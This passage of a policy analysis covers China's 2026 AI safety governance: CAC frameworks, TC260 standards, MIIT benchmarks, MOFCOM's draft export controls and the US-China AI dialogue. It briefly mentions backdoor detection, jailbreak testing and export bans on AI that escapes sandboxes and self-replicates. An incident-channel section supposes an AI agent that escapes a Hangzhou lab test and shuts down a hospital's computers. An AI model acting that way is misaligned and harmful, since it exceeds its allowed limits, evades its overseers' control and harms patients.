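The framework is guidance, so companies have no legal duty to follow it. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman describing its contents as recommendations. 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) carries a state television interview in which Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, said regulators could still measure companies against the framework. A company that ignored it might therefore have more difficulty with the CAC, even without breaking a rule.

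The framework's drafters came mainly from the CAC's side of the government. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's centre for data and technology, which worked with other research institutes and companies. Wang Zhiwei, an official from that centre, said in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needed regular professional tests to detect contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safety barriers.

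In the same report, Li Yangchun of the cyberspace academy described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. This could work well for frontier models if the third parties were competent and independent. Li did not say who they would be, or what would happen if a company refused them access.

### New standards and tests in 2026

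On 20 March 2026, before the third framework came out, TC260 announced a working group on AI safety standards and began recruiting members, according to Trivium China's *China establishes dedicated working group for AI safety standards* (2026). The group, WG9, gives AI safety a permanent place in the committee. It could help turn the frameworks' general advice into precise requirements, such as how long a test should last or how much access testers need.

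On 29 June, at a meeting chaired by Premier Li Qiang, the State Council also called for better rules on ethics, testing and certification. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) concluded that Beijing was preparing to control the release of models. That may turn out to be right, because the State Council has the authority to impose such a system. But the passages Trivium quotes are about testing in general. They do not require a model to pass a test before release or make any ministry responsible for testing it.

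Two weeks later, a different government body, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre under MIIT, invited companies and experts to help build its own safety benchmark. It said that existing frameworks did not meet the needs of safety governance. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories and use automated stress tests alongside human judgement.

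The centre plans to measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and its tests include attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. None of the six headings is about whether a model can hack into a network or help design a pathogen, though some of the 31 risks may cover those abilities. MIIT already has a testing platform at CAICT, so the new benchmark could give companies two sets of scores from the same ministry.

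On 15 July 2026, TC260 published a draft standard for grading the risks of AI applications. Developers and operators would classify an application by where people use it, what task it does, and how capable and autonomous it is. They would give it one of five grades, from low to extraordinarily major, based on how likely harm is and how severe it would be. If an application qualified for more than one grade, the strictest would apply. China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027. The year may be a misprint, since 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after publication.

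The draft counts a system's abilities as a reason for stricter treatment, which the May 2026 opinions on agents did not clearly do. Its weakness is that it grades applications rather than models. The same model might power a recipe assistant with a low grade and a hospital system with a high one, while the developer's internal copy might have no grade. The draft thresholds for export controls, covered in a later section, define the models themselves. Companies would also do the grading themselves, so the result would depend on whether they knew, and admitted, what their models could do.

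The planned mandatory standard for agents could have more force than any of these, because Chinese companies must comply with mandatory national standards, while most others are voluntary. Public accounts do not make clear which body is in charge of the draft. TC260 would be a natural choice because of its work on agents, but MIIT also has a strong claim because of its work on software and industrial standards.

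| Initiative | Date | Lead | Effect on the expertise-authority gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working group on AI safety standards | March 2026 | TC260, under CAC guidance | Could bring technical expertise closer to the CAC |
| Call for testing and certification rules | June 2026 | State Council | Adds political support, but no named tester |
| Safety benchmark | July 2026 | MIIT research centre | Adds a tester alongside CAICT |
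| Draft standard for grading risks | July 2026 | TC260 | Gives companies a common scale, which they apply themselves |
| Mandatory standard for agents | In preparation | Not publicly clear | Could make tests compulsory for agents |

TC260's projects are the most likely to narrow the expertise-authority gap, because the CAC already has a procedure in which companies must meet the committee's requirements. MIIT's benchmark has no comparable role in decisions about a model's release. It might still be useful, since a second test can catch problems the first one missed, but a developer that failed one and passed the other would send officials the better result.

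Even with better standards, the CAC would still depend on engineers at other organizations. Suppose Alibaba finished a closed model that was unusually good at breaking into computers. Alibaba could test it and keep the results to itself. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could examine it if Alibaba agreed. The CAC could ask questions when Alibaba made its filing for a public service, and could perhaps bring in one of the laboratories to help, but by then Alibaba's own staff might have been using the model for months.

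The State Council could close the gap with a regulation that requires developers to give a named laboratory access to their most capable models before using or releasing them, and that specifies what the CAC should do with the results. Chinese researchers could probably start on such tests fairly quickly. The government would first have to decide whether the laboratory should be MIIT's, Shanghai's or Beijing's, a choice it avoided when it created CnAISDA.

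## The draft export controls and the definition of a frontier model

In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) proposed a definition of the most capable models, to specify which models a company would need a licence to export. Neither the CAC's filing procedure nor TC260's draft standard for grading applications defines such a category.

### MOFCOM's power over technology

China's Foreign Trade Law lets MOFCOM ban or restrict technology exports on grounds that include national security. MOFCOM and other State Council departments publish a catalogue of the banned and restricted technologies. According to Mondaq's guide for makers of industrial equipment, MOFCOM can also temporarily restrict a technology outside the catalogue if the State Council approves. A separate law covers military and dual-use items.

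Some AI technologies have been in the catalogue since 2020. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Beijing added algorithms that year, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its US assets. Any sale that included TikTok's recommendation algorithm would then need Chinese approval.

On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and the science ministry, MOST, issued Announcement 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, including 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. In answers to the press that IT之家 reprinted, MOFCOM called the revision routine. It also warned that hostile groups could use AI-written malware against infrastructure, defence and government systems, and said it wanted AI to stay under human control.

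### Bans and licences

The draft would ban the export of six of the 23 AI technologies and restrict the other 17, which companies could export only with a government licence, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. Two English-language guides describe the entries in detail: *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the US law firm Akin, and *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, by Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI.

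| Subject | Proposed ban | Proposed licence |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | AI that writes malicious code, adapts it and hides it from defences | AI that helps find software flaws |
| Training data | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on China's "important data" |
| Large models | None | Weights, source code and other core technology of models that meet one of three tests |
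| Agents | High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Planning, cooperation between agents and use of tools, above set levels |
| Detection of synthetic media | Accurate systems for checking data that crosses China's borders | Other highly accurate detection systems |
| Language and voice | None | Voice recognition, and translation of Chinese and minority languages |
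| Hardware | None | Design of certain AI and memory chips, and technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |

The ban on malicious-code technology comes closest to a list of dangerous abilities. According to Colville, it covers technology with high success rates at writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping sandboxes and self-replicating. According to Akin, the technology must also be able to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exporting technology that finds software flaws would need only a licence, presumably because defenders need the same ability.

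### Three tests for a large model

A large model's core technology would need a licence if the model met any one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten.

ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, traces the first number to an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023. The US government used the number again in an export rule that it issued in January 2025 and withdrew that May. California also used it in its AI safety law, SB 53. MOFCOM said it had consulted international practice in drafting the controls.

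No released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October 2026. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2×10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. The parameter test therefore matters more for now, and four Chinese models already met it.

The two tests give different results because many Chinese models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model processes each piece of text. By a common rule of thumb, the number of training operations is about 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters active at one time and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B appears from its name to have 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens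 to reach 10²⁶ operations. A model of the same size that used all its parameters at once would reach that number with about 7 trillion tokens.

A developer could avoid the parameter test by building a model with just under 2 trillion parameters, as ChinaTalk points out. But the industry is moving toward larger models. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. MOFCOM has promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, and it may have to raise the threshold fairly soon if it wants to control only frontier models.

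The ranking test is much vaguer. According to ChinaTalk, it relies on public evaluations by "mainstream" testing organisations and large industrial platforms, without naming any. The rankings can measure general performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or other qualities. A cheap, mediocre model could therefore qualify because many people use it. Officials would judge the ranking at the time of export, so a model could come under the controls after a company signed a contract but before it delivered the weights.

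### The condition on important data

Early reports disagreed about how these tests combine with the entry on "important data". China's internet regulator defines such data broadly as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. A Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times described the parameter test as applying to models trained on important data. On that reading, a company could freely export a 3-trillion-parameter model trained only on ordinary web pages.

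The lawyers read the draft differently, and they are probably right. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat important data as a separate reason for control, with its own exceptions, and Akin and Colville also list it separately. The 3-trillion-parameter model would need a licence because of its size, but a much smaller model could need one because of its training data, even if the data never left China.

The important-data entry has two exceptions. The first applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data, the model does not substantially improve research on core technologies in the field concerned, the developer takes the necessary security measures, and the model's output does not reproduce the data. The second applies if anyone can legally obtain the important data. A model that met any of the three other tests would still be controlled.

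### Kimi K3 under the draft

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters, so it meets the size test, which alone would be enough to require a licence. If Epoch's estimates are right, it does not meet the computing test. It may meet the ranking test, because it topped a major coding leaderboard in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Only Moonshot knows whether the training data included important data.

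However, the draft excludes AI technology already in the public domain, and Moonshot had promised to publish K3's full weights by 27 July, so the weights would need no licence once published. Moonshot would still need permission to sell its unpublished source code, training methods and saved intermediate versions of the model to a company in, say, Singapore.

The rules for K3's successor would depend on how the model reached foreign users. MOFCOM's answers to the press describe most of these routes.

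| Route abroad for a restricted model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Access through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| A light version on a phone or other device | Outside the controls |
| Installation on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| New open release of the weights | Automatic licence |
| Delivery of unpublished weights to a foreign customer | Ordinary licence |

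Under the last two rows, Moonshot would need an ordinary licence to give the weights to one German hospital, but an automatic one to give them to everybody, including the hospital. This makes little sense as a way to keep a dangerous model out of the wrong hands, but more sense as industrial policy. Open release has won Chinese developers users and influence around the world, and the government has said it wants to encourage such releases.

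The effect of the draft controls therefore depends largely on what "automatic" means. MOFCOM said exporters could basically proceed as soon as they reported a release. Colville asks whether the licence will be little more than paperwork or a new way to control open-source AI, and the ministry has not published enough detail to tell. If officials could delay an application, foreign developers who build on Chinese weights would be among the first affected. According to ChinaTalk, companies have an incentive to publish large models before the rules become final.

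Lawyers have found other gaps. Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that MOFCOM has not fully defined a "light" version for devices. Mondaq describes a dispute over whether each software update to a machine already abroad is a new export. Treating each update as one would seriously inconvenience a robot manufacturer that improves its model every month. MOFCOM's assurance about APIs also mentions only restricted models, so it is less clear whether foreigners could use a banned model, such as one trained on core data, through an API.

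### Registration before adoption

One part of Announcement 48 took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, anyone who exports a listed technology must first register the export with MOFCOM, and this includes exports that had begun but not finished on 16 October. 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) gives three events that require registration:

- a transfer of ownership to someone abroad;
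- permission for someone abroad to use the technology;
- a change that puts the technology's owner or actual controller outside China.

MOFCOM can add others. The exporter has to decide whether its technology is on the list, and then report the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price.

ChinaTalk finds no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a requirement, which weakens MOFCOM's claim that this revision is routine. The form also covers exports without a contract, which may be meant for open releases and code that companies share within a corporate group. ChinaTalk thinks Beijing is collecting data to better decide what to license.

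On 22 October an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered the open release of models and their licensing for overseas use, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The speed suggests that officials wanted to reassure the industry. DeepSeek had no model above 2 trillion parameters, so it may have registered because of a high ranking or another entry on the list, or to be safe. Registration is not a licence, and it gives little indication of how officials would treat an application under the final rules.

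Comments closed on 15 November. There is no public sign that the ministries have since adopted the revised catalogue, though the evidence is thin. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still called the changes proposed, but the law firm seems to have written it while the consultation was open. The bans and licences for AI appear to be still in draft as of December 2026, while the duty to register is in force.

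### Who would decide on a licence

MOFCOM writes the catalogue with MOST, but under the existing procedure, companies apply to their province's commerce department. Mondaq's 2025 guide to technology exports describes two stages. First, the company applies before signing a contract, and the commerce department reviews the application with the science authorities, who help assess the technology. If they approve it, the company receives a letter of intent and signs the contract. In the second stage, it applies for the export licence.

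Zhejiang's officials would therefore receive applications from Alibaba and DeepSeek, both in Hangzhou, while Beijing's would receive Moonshot's. Both would be judging some of their most successful local companies, and they would have little precedent to follow. Mondaq found that few companies had applied to export restricted technologies and that there was no public record of the results. Officials decided each case separately, and a company's fame, market share or influence on public opinion might affect the outcome.

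Provincial officials probably wouldn't decide alone whether the weights of a leading model could go abroad. MOFCOM could ask to see such cases first, and officials who expected trouble would have good reason to consult Beijing. But it is unclear whether the final rules will give the decision to the central government, or who would test a model if the application depended on its hacking ability.

The drafting involved more bodies than the two that signed. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) reported in July that MOFCOM had been leading closed-door talks since June with the state planning agency and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, so the October draft is fairly mild by comparison. MOFCOM later said that it and MOST had worked with industry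 regulators, research institutes, trade associations and major companies. It did not name them, so outsiders can't tell whether the CAC, the MSS or any model-testing laboratory had a say in the thresholds.

### Manus and overseas restructuring

The NDRC uses a different tool, the security review, to keep AI technology in China. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, which had started in China and moved to Singapore. ChinaTalk reports that MOFCOM reviewed the deal first, and that the NDRC then led a security review that reversed it. Manus is probably the case behind the Asia Society's remark about overseas restructuring, given the NDRC's role and the company's move to Singapore.

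The authorities had not specified which rules the deal violated. About a month after the order to undo it, the State Council published rules on overseas deals. The Jerusalem Post described them as the first comprehensive legal basis for unwinding completed overseas transactions. The rules, which took effect on 1 July, also require authorisation for exports of restricted technology and related data.

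Announcement 48 could bring MOFCOM into such cases earlier, because a foreign takeover of a company with listed technology now requires registration. ChinaTalk expects a similar deal to need an export licence once the catalogue is final, but that would be true only if the company's agents met the draft's technical thresholds. For a less advanced start-up, the government would still have to rely on its investment review or the State Council's new rules.

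Minority investments are harder to classify. Before the draft, some local commerce departments thought buying shares in a company could count as exporting its technology, while others thought it did not if the technology's owner stayed the same. The new test of "actual control" settles this for outright takeovers, but The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) lists minority investments among the open questions. A foreign fund that bought 20 per cent of a Chinese laboratory might therefore have to consult both MOFCOM and the NDRC, and clearance from one might not satisfy the other.

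### What an export power gives over release at home

Suppose Moonshot trained a model that was far better at hacking than K3. MOFCOM's draft would not stop Moonshot from using the model internally or from offering it to the Chinese public after a filing with the CAC. If the model fell only under the licensing entries, Moonshot could also sell access abroad through an API, and a foreign criminal with an account could try to misuse it. MOFCOM's powers would begin when Moonshot wanted to publish the weights or give them to someone abroad.

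MOFCOM could still have considerable power over publication. Refusing a licence for an open release would probably stop the release inside China too, since a developer that publishes a file for Chinese users can hardly be sure that foreigners won't copy it. The CAC's 2023 measures do not address the publication of weights, so an export licence could fill part of that gap. But MOFCOM has proposed to make these licences automatic. To block a dangerous model, it would have to abandon that proposal or argue that the model fell under the ban on malicious-code technology. That argument would be difficult to make about a general-purpose model if the category depends on whether a system is mainly intended for sensitive uses, as Jincheng Tongda & Neal think it may.

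The three tests for large models suit a ministry without its own evaluators. Officials can read the parameter count and the number of training operations from a company's records and rely on other organisations for the rankings. None of the tests measures danger directly. A small model specialised in attacking power stations would not meet any of them, though the cyber entries might cover it. ChinaTalk classifies the entry on frontier models as mainly a protection of intellectual property. The safety ranking supports that view, because a model ranked among the world's ten safest would need a licence.

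The CAC could adopt MOFCOM's threshold and require tests of every model above 2 trillion parameters before its release in China. It lacks the legal grounds and the testers to do this, and it would also need a reason to think that size is a good enough sign of risk. In the meantime, MOFCOM's registrations might be more useful to the CAC because they could show which developers hold listed technology and where they intend to send it, though the CAC would have to ask MOFCOM for that information.

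## Who represents China in talks on AI

MOFCOM, which drafted the export controls, also announced the results of a new AI dialogue with the United States in September 2026. The dialogue was part of trade negotiations led by a vice premier. At earlier meetings on AI, China's lead representatives had come from the science ministry, the foreign ministry and a different vice premier's office.

### Four meetings, four leads

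| Meeting | Chinese lead | Other Chinese bodies named |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, UK, November 2023 | Wu Zhaohui, vice-minister at MOST | None |
| US-China talks, Geneva, May 2024 | Foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania | MOST, NDRC, CAC, MIIT, Central Foreign Affairs Commission |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Zhang Guoqing, vice premier | None |
| US-China dialogue, New York, September 2026 | He Lifeng, vice premier | None |

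The first three rows are based on Sheehan. Wu is a former AI scientist, so he suited a summit about the dangers of advanced models. The Geneva delegation was the broadest of the four and included most of the civilian bodies that write or coordinate AI policy, plus the party commission that directs diplomacy. The published list did not include the intelligence service, the police or the army, though a government can leave people off such a list.

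Accounts of the Paris delegation differ. Sheehan names Zhang, a vice premier whose responsibilities include MIIT, and thinks the choice may reflect the summit's change of emphasis and China's greater interest in it. But Chinese leaders also believed that Britain had invited them to its summit at the last minute, whereas France invited them early and at the level of national leaders. The step up from a vice-minister to a vice premier is therefore weak evidence that industrial officials had taken over AI diplomacy from scientists.

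### The foreign ministry's AI coordinator

Within the foreign ministry, the Department of Arms Control coordinates AI policy, and its head has the title of coordinator for AI affairs. Sheehan thinks a delegation led by this department would be better than the one at the Geneva talks, which the regional department led. Arms control officials are at least used to negotiating about dangerous technology.

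The coordinator has no authority outside the foreign ministry. If American officials asked how China tests models for hacking ability, the coordinator could pass the question to the CAC but could not make it answer. Wang Yi, the foreign minister, has more standing than his ministry because he sits on the Politburo and runs the office of the foreign affairs commission. But that commission directs foreign policy and does not supervise Chinese AI developers.

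The ministry can still state principles on its own, and it has continued to do so since trade officials took over the bilateral talks. On 23 October 2026, Wang called for China and the United States to discuss global rules and standards, according to Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). He did not propose a particular rule, which would probably have required the agreement of the ministries that would have to enforce it.

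### From the Beijing summit to the New York talks

President Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. On 19 May a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo did not say who would lead the talks for China.

The talks could go through either diplomatic or economic officials. In a briefing after the summit, Wang described a political and diplomatic channel run by his own officials and a separate one for the economic and trade teams, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Sheehan expected the NDRC or the foreign ministry to lead the delegation. He also noted reports that Liao Min, a vice-minister of finance, had helped set up the dialogue with Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. China's finance ministry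 has little to do with AI policy, but it is the natural counterpart of the US Treasury.

An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, written around the time of the summit, had already mentioned reports that the trade teams were coordinating the issue. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that the governments had still announced few details by July.

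The trade teams met in New York on 20 September. He Lifeng led for China, opposite Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in only one sentence, at the end of a report on trade. Four days later a MOFCOM spokesman called the exchange the two countries' first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva, outside that mechanism.

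Xi made a state visit to the United States later that week, and on 25 and 26 September the two governments published what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two texts. They match closely. Both establish a dialogue on risks and benefits, promise another round in or by November, and provide a communication channel for incidents. The main difference is that the White House uses Trump's term "super intelligence" where Beijing uses "AI".

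The foreign ministry had published the outcome, but MOFCOM explained on 28 September who was responsible for it. MOFCOM said that He Lifeng and Scott Bessent would establish the dialogue as the two sides' leads on trade, and that the AI agreement was one of the results of their trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

The same day, a journalist asked Guo whether the new arrangement was closer to American thinking than to China's. China had long argued for broad, multilateral rules on AI, while Washington preferred narrow work on safety and warnings. According to Lianhe Zaobao, Guo replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to talk to the United States. Guo avoided the question, but his reply shows the foreign ministry defending its multilateral policy while another part of the government ran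 the bilateral talks.

### What the trade track implies

The trade teams were probably the easiest choice because they had already held eight rounds of consultations, knew each other and had a schedule. The Fudan analysis gives roughly this explanation. He Lifeng also outranks any minister, and his old ties to the NDRC give him some access to the body that reportedly coordinates AI policy. An arms control official would have started without the established talks, the rank or the NDRC ties.

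He does not have authority over everyone he would need, including the CAC and the security services. There is also no public sign that He brought people who test models. Chinese reports of the New York session do not mention any AI regulator, laboratory or security agency. Such people may have attended or written his briefing papers, but the Chinese government named the regulators it brought to Geneva.

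The trade track also puts AI safety next to the subjects on which the two countries disagree most, so the Fudan analysis expected the dialogue to lean towards export controls. An official who wants help with a runaway AI agent may have to ask for it in a meeting that also covers chips, rare earths and soybeans, and either side could make cooperation on one subject depend on concessions on another. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips and to rented computing power abroad. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the National Security Council had directed and written the rule with the department run by Bessent, the official dealing with China's lead on AI safety.

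The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If it collapsed, He and Bessent might stop meeting, and the AI dialogue could stop with them. But the link to trade might instead protect the dialogue, because neither government can easily abandon trade talks.

### Bessent's agenda and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents, but VOA noted that he did not say whether it was working yet.

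EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list these subjects. Beijing may have accepted them in private. But a trade delegation that came without China's testers would find it difficult to discuss testing before release.

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese account does not mention the incident channel or specify who should coordinate.

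Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government put this in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi's published remark about human control is consistent with Bessent's account but too general to confirm it.

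If Xi did agree, the Central Military Commission would have to carry out the agreement, and He Lifeng has no known role in the commission. The Chinese and US militaries hold their own talks. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and another group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The article does not mention AI in connection with either meeting.

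United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that China and the United States had set the next AI dialogue for 27 November and were still preparing it through the trade mechanism. It is unclear whether the meeting went ahead. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in early December, so responsibility for the dialogue could still move to other officials at short notice.

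### Following one incident through the channel

Suppose an AI agent escaped from a test at a laboratory in Hangzhou and shut down the computers of a hospital in Ohio. The incident channel would work only if someone in China learned about the escape, judged it serious, and told Washington.

The laboratory would probably find out first. Since November 2025, CAC measures have required companies that run networks to report the more serious cybersecurity incidents. An ordinary company has up to four hours to tell its provincial cyberspace office, which must report the most serious cases to the CAC in Beijing within another hour. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to tell their sector's regulator and the police.

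These measures suit a company whose own systems have been damaged. The Hangzhou laboratory's computers might be working normally, and its lawyers could argue that the incident had happened to the hospital. If the agent had escaped through a flaw in one of the laboratory's own products, the rules on vulnerabilities would also require the laboratory to report the flaw to MIIT within two days, but the report would not have to mention what happened in Ohio.

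Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. China's existing rules already require some of this reporting, but they don't clearly cover an AI agent that causes damage abroad, so Beijing might first hear about its escape from the Americans.

Someone would then have to decide whether the escape was serious enough to use the channel. China's cybersecurity measures grade incidents by factors such as downtime, the number of people whose data leaks and financial losses. The two governments have published no threshold for the channel. Lianhe Zaobao reported that when He and Bessent discussed the idea in September, they had in mind major incidents that rise to the level of national security.

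The experts VOA interviewed differ on which AI incidents would need to be reported. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent accessing websites or other internet resources without permission, so the Hangzhou case would qualify once the agent entered the hospital's network. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, so the case would not qualify until the computers went down. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Beijing would have much less reason to report an attack if one of its own agencies was responsible.

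Several Chinese bodies could claim the right to decide when to tell a foreign government about the escape. The CAC would have the laboratory's report, the police might be treating the escape as a crime, and the MSS could argue that it was a national security matter and should stay secret. No public document assigns such decisions about AI incidents to any of them.

It is unclear who in China would take an urgent call about an AI incident. He Lifeng leads the dialogue, but he is a vice premier with a large economic portfolio and is unlikely to be available at all hours. The foreign ministry talks to foreign governments every day, but it might know nothing about the incident. CNCERT, the network emergency centre, has suitable technical staff. Triolo thinks the channel would need similar staff dedicated to it, in an existing AI safety institution or a new regulatory body. CnAISDA might formally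 qualify as such an institution, but it would probably have to hire the staff first.

| Step | Likely Chinese body | What is settled in public |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the incident | Provincial cyberspace office, then the CAC | Reporting rules for network incidents, with doubtful coverage of harm done elsewhere |
| Judge it serious enough to share | CAC, MSS or MPS | No threshold and no named decision-maker |
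| Approve a message abroad | He Lifeng, or leaders above him | Unknown |
| Contact Washington | He's team, the foreign ministry or CNCERT | Channel agreed, staff not named |
| Act on an American warning | CAC, MIIT or MPS | Unassigned |

The last row covers messages from Washington to Beijing. If Washington warned He's team that a Chinese model was attacking American hospitals, the team would have to find a ministry able to order the developer to shut the model down. He could fairly easily press MIIT to act, but he might have to go through Cai Qi to get the CAC to act.

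Christopher LaRoche argues in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, cited by EconoTimes, that delay is dangerous because the Americans could mistake an accident for an attack. He notes that the two countries lack shared criteria for notifying each other and a common understanding of how to respond. If Chinese officials had to consult three ministries and two senior leaders before speaking, the Americans would have to guess what had happened in the meantime. In a grave enough crisis, Trump and Xi could talk directly. Sisson would expect communication to reach them quickly if an incident affected the systems that control nuclear weapons. The channel is most needed for less serious incidents, which the leaders may not hear about in time.

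### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has a separate body for multilateral diplomacy on AI, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Hsiao (2026) reported in *China moves to institutionalize its vision for global AI governance* that Xi endorsed the new intergovernmental organization, which is based in Shanghai, at the opening of the city's World AI Conference in July 2026, along with measures aimed at developing countries. The organization could give China a forum to promote its ideas about AI without first reaching agreement with Washington.

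It is not publicly clear which Chinese ministry runs the project or will manage China's part in it. The foreign ministry is the obvious candidate because it handles the United Nations and multilateral AI policy. The NDRC is another, since it published China's action plan for international cooperation on AI in the same month. Neither body's involvement would allow the organisation to inspect a Chinese model, and there is no sign that the incident channel with the United States will go through the organisation.

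### Whether unclear ownership or mistrust is the larger obstacle

Some difficulties in the talks come from how China divides authority. Sheehan observes that the Chinese officials best placed to talk to Americans often lack real power, and that powerful officials often don't have the experience or the wish to talk to foreigners. On this view, Washington can't get a firm commitment on testing because no Chinese negotiator controls the testers, and other ministries may give little weight to a promise made by one ministry.

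Other observers put more weight on rivalry. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that the relationship allows. The United States is ahead in AI and wants to stay there, and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Trump said after the summit that he did not want to combine the two countries' AI programmes. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compares the two governments' accounts of the May summit and finds that they used the same phrase to mean different things.

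Chinese officials have their own reasons for caution. Jeannette Chu, a former US export control attaché in Beijing, has defended the dialogue as a way for Washington to see China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities, and perhaps learn how to exploit them. Her argument appeared in the South China Morning Post, and it would give the Ministry of State Security (MSS) a reason not to send China's best testers to the next meeting. The absence of such people from published accounts could therefore be due to mistrust rather than unclear authority.

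Events in 2026 count against the strong claim that unclear responsibility for frontier AI prevents agreement. Between May and September, China agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel, though it had no single body in charge of frontier AI at the start or end of that period. The leaders wanted a result and gave the job to people who already negotiated with each other. The Geneva talks of 2024 also count against the claim, since China brought nearly every relevant civilian body and the talks still did not become a regular dialogue.

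Mistrust probably explains why the two governments have agreed to so little. Even if Beijing gave one agency full authority over frontier AI, the United States would still be unlikely to share its methods for testing a model like Mythos, because those methods also reveal what such a model can do. Unclear responsibility within China is the better reason to doubt that its side of the incident channel would work when needed, since the laboratory in Hangzhou still wouldn't know whom to call if relations improved. This second problem is also easier to fix, because Beijing could set a reporting requirement and name a duty officer without Washington's cooperation.

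## How the United States divides the same work

At least eight US federal bodies work on frontier AI, and the Asia Society found that none of them combines the five functions of ownership. An official in Beijing with an urgent warning about an AI agent therefore might not know whom to call in Washington either. Unlike China's government, the US government has specialist model testers on its own staff, but no federal law requires companies to submit models to them before release.

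### Where each function sits

| Function | Main US bodies | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Technical evaluation | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), National Security Agency (NSA), National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | Depends largely on developers' consent |
| National-security review | NSA, Office of the National Cyber Director | Concentrates on cyber attacks |
| Industrial policy | Commerce Department and its export office, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | No general power over the release of models |
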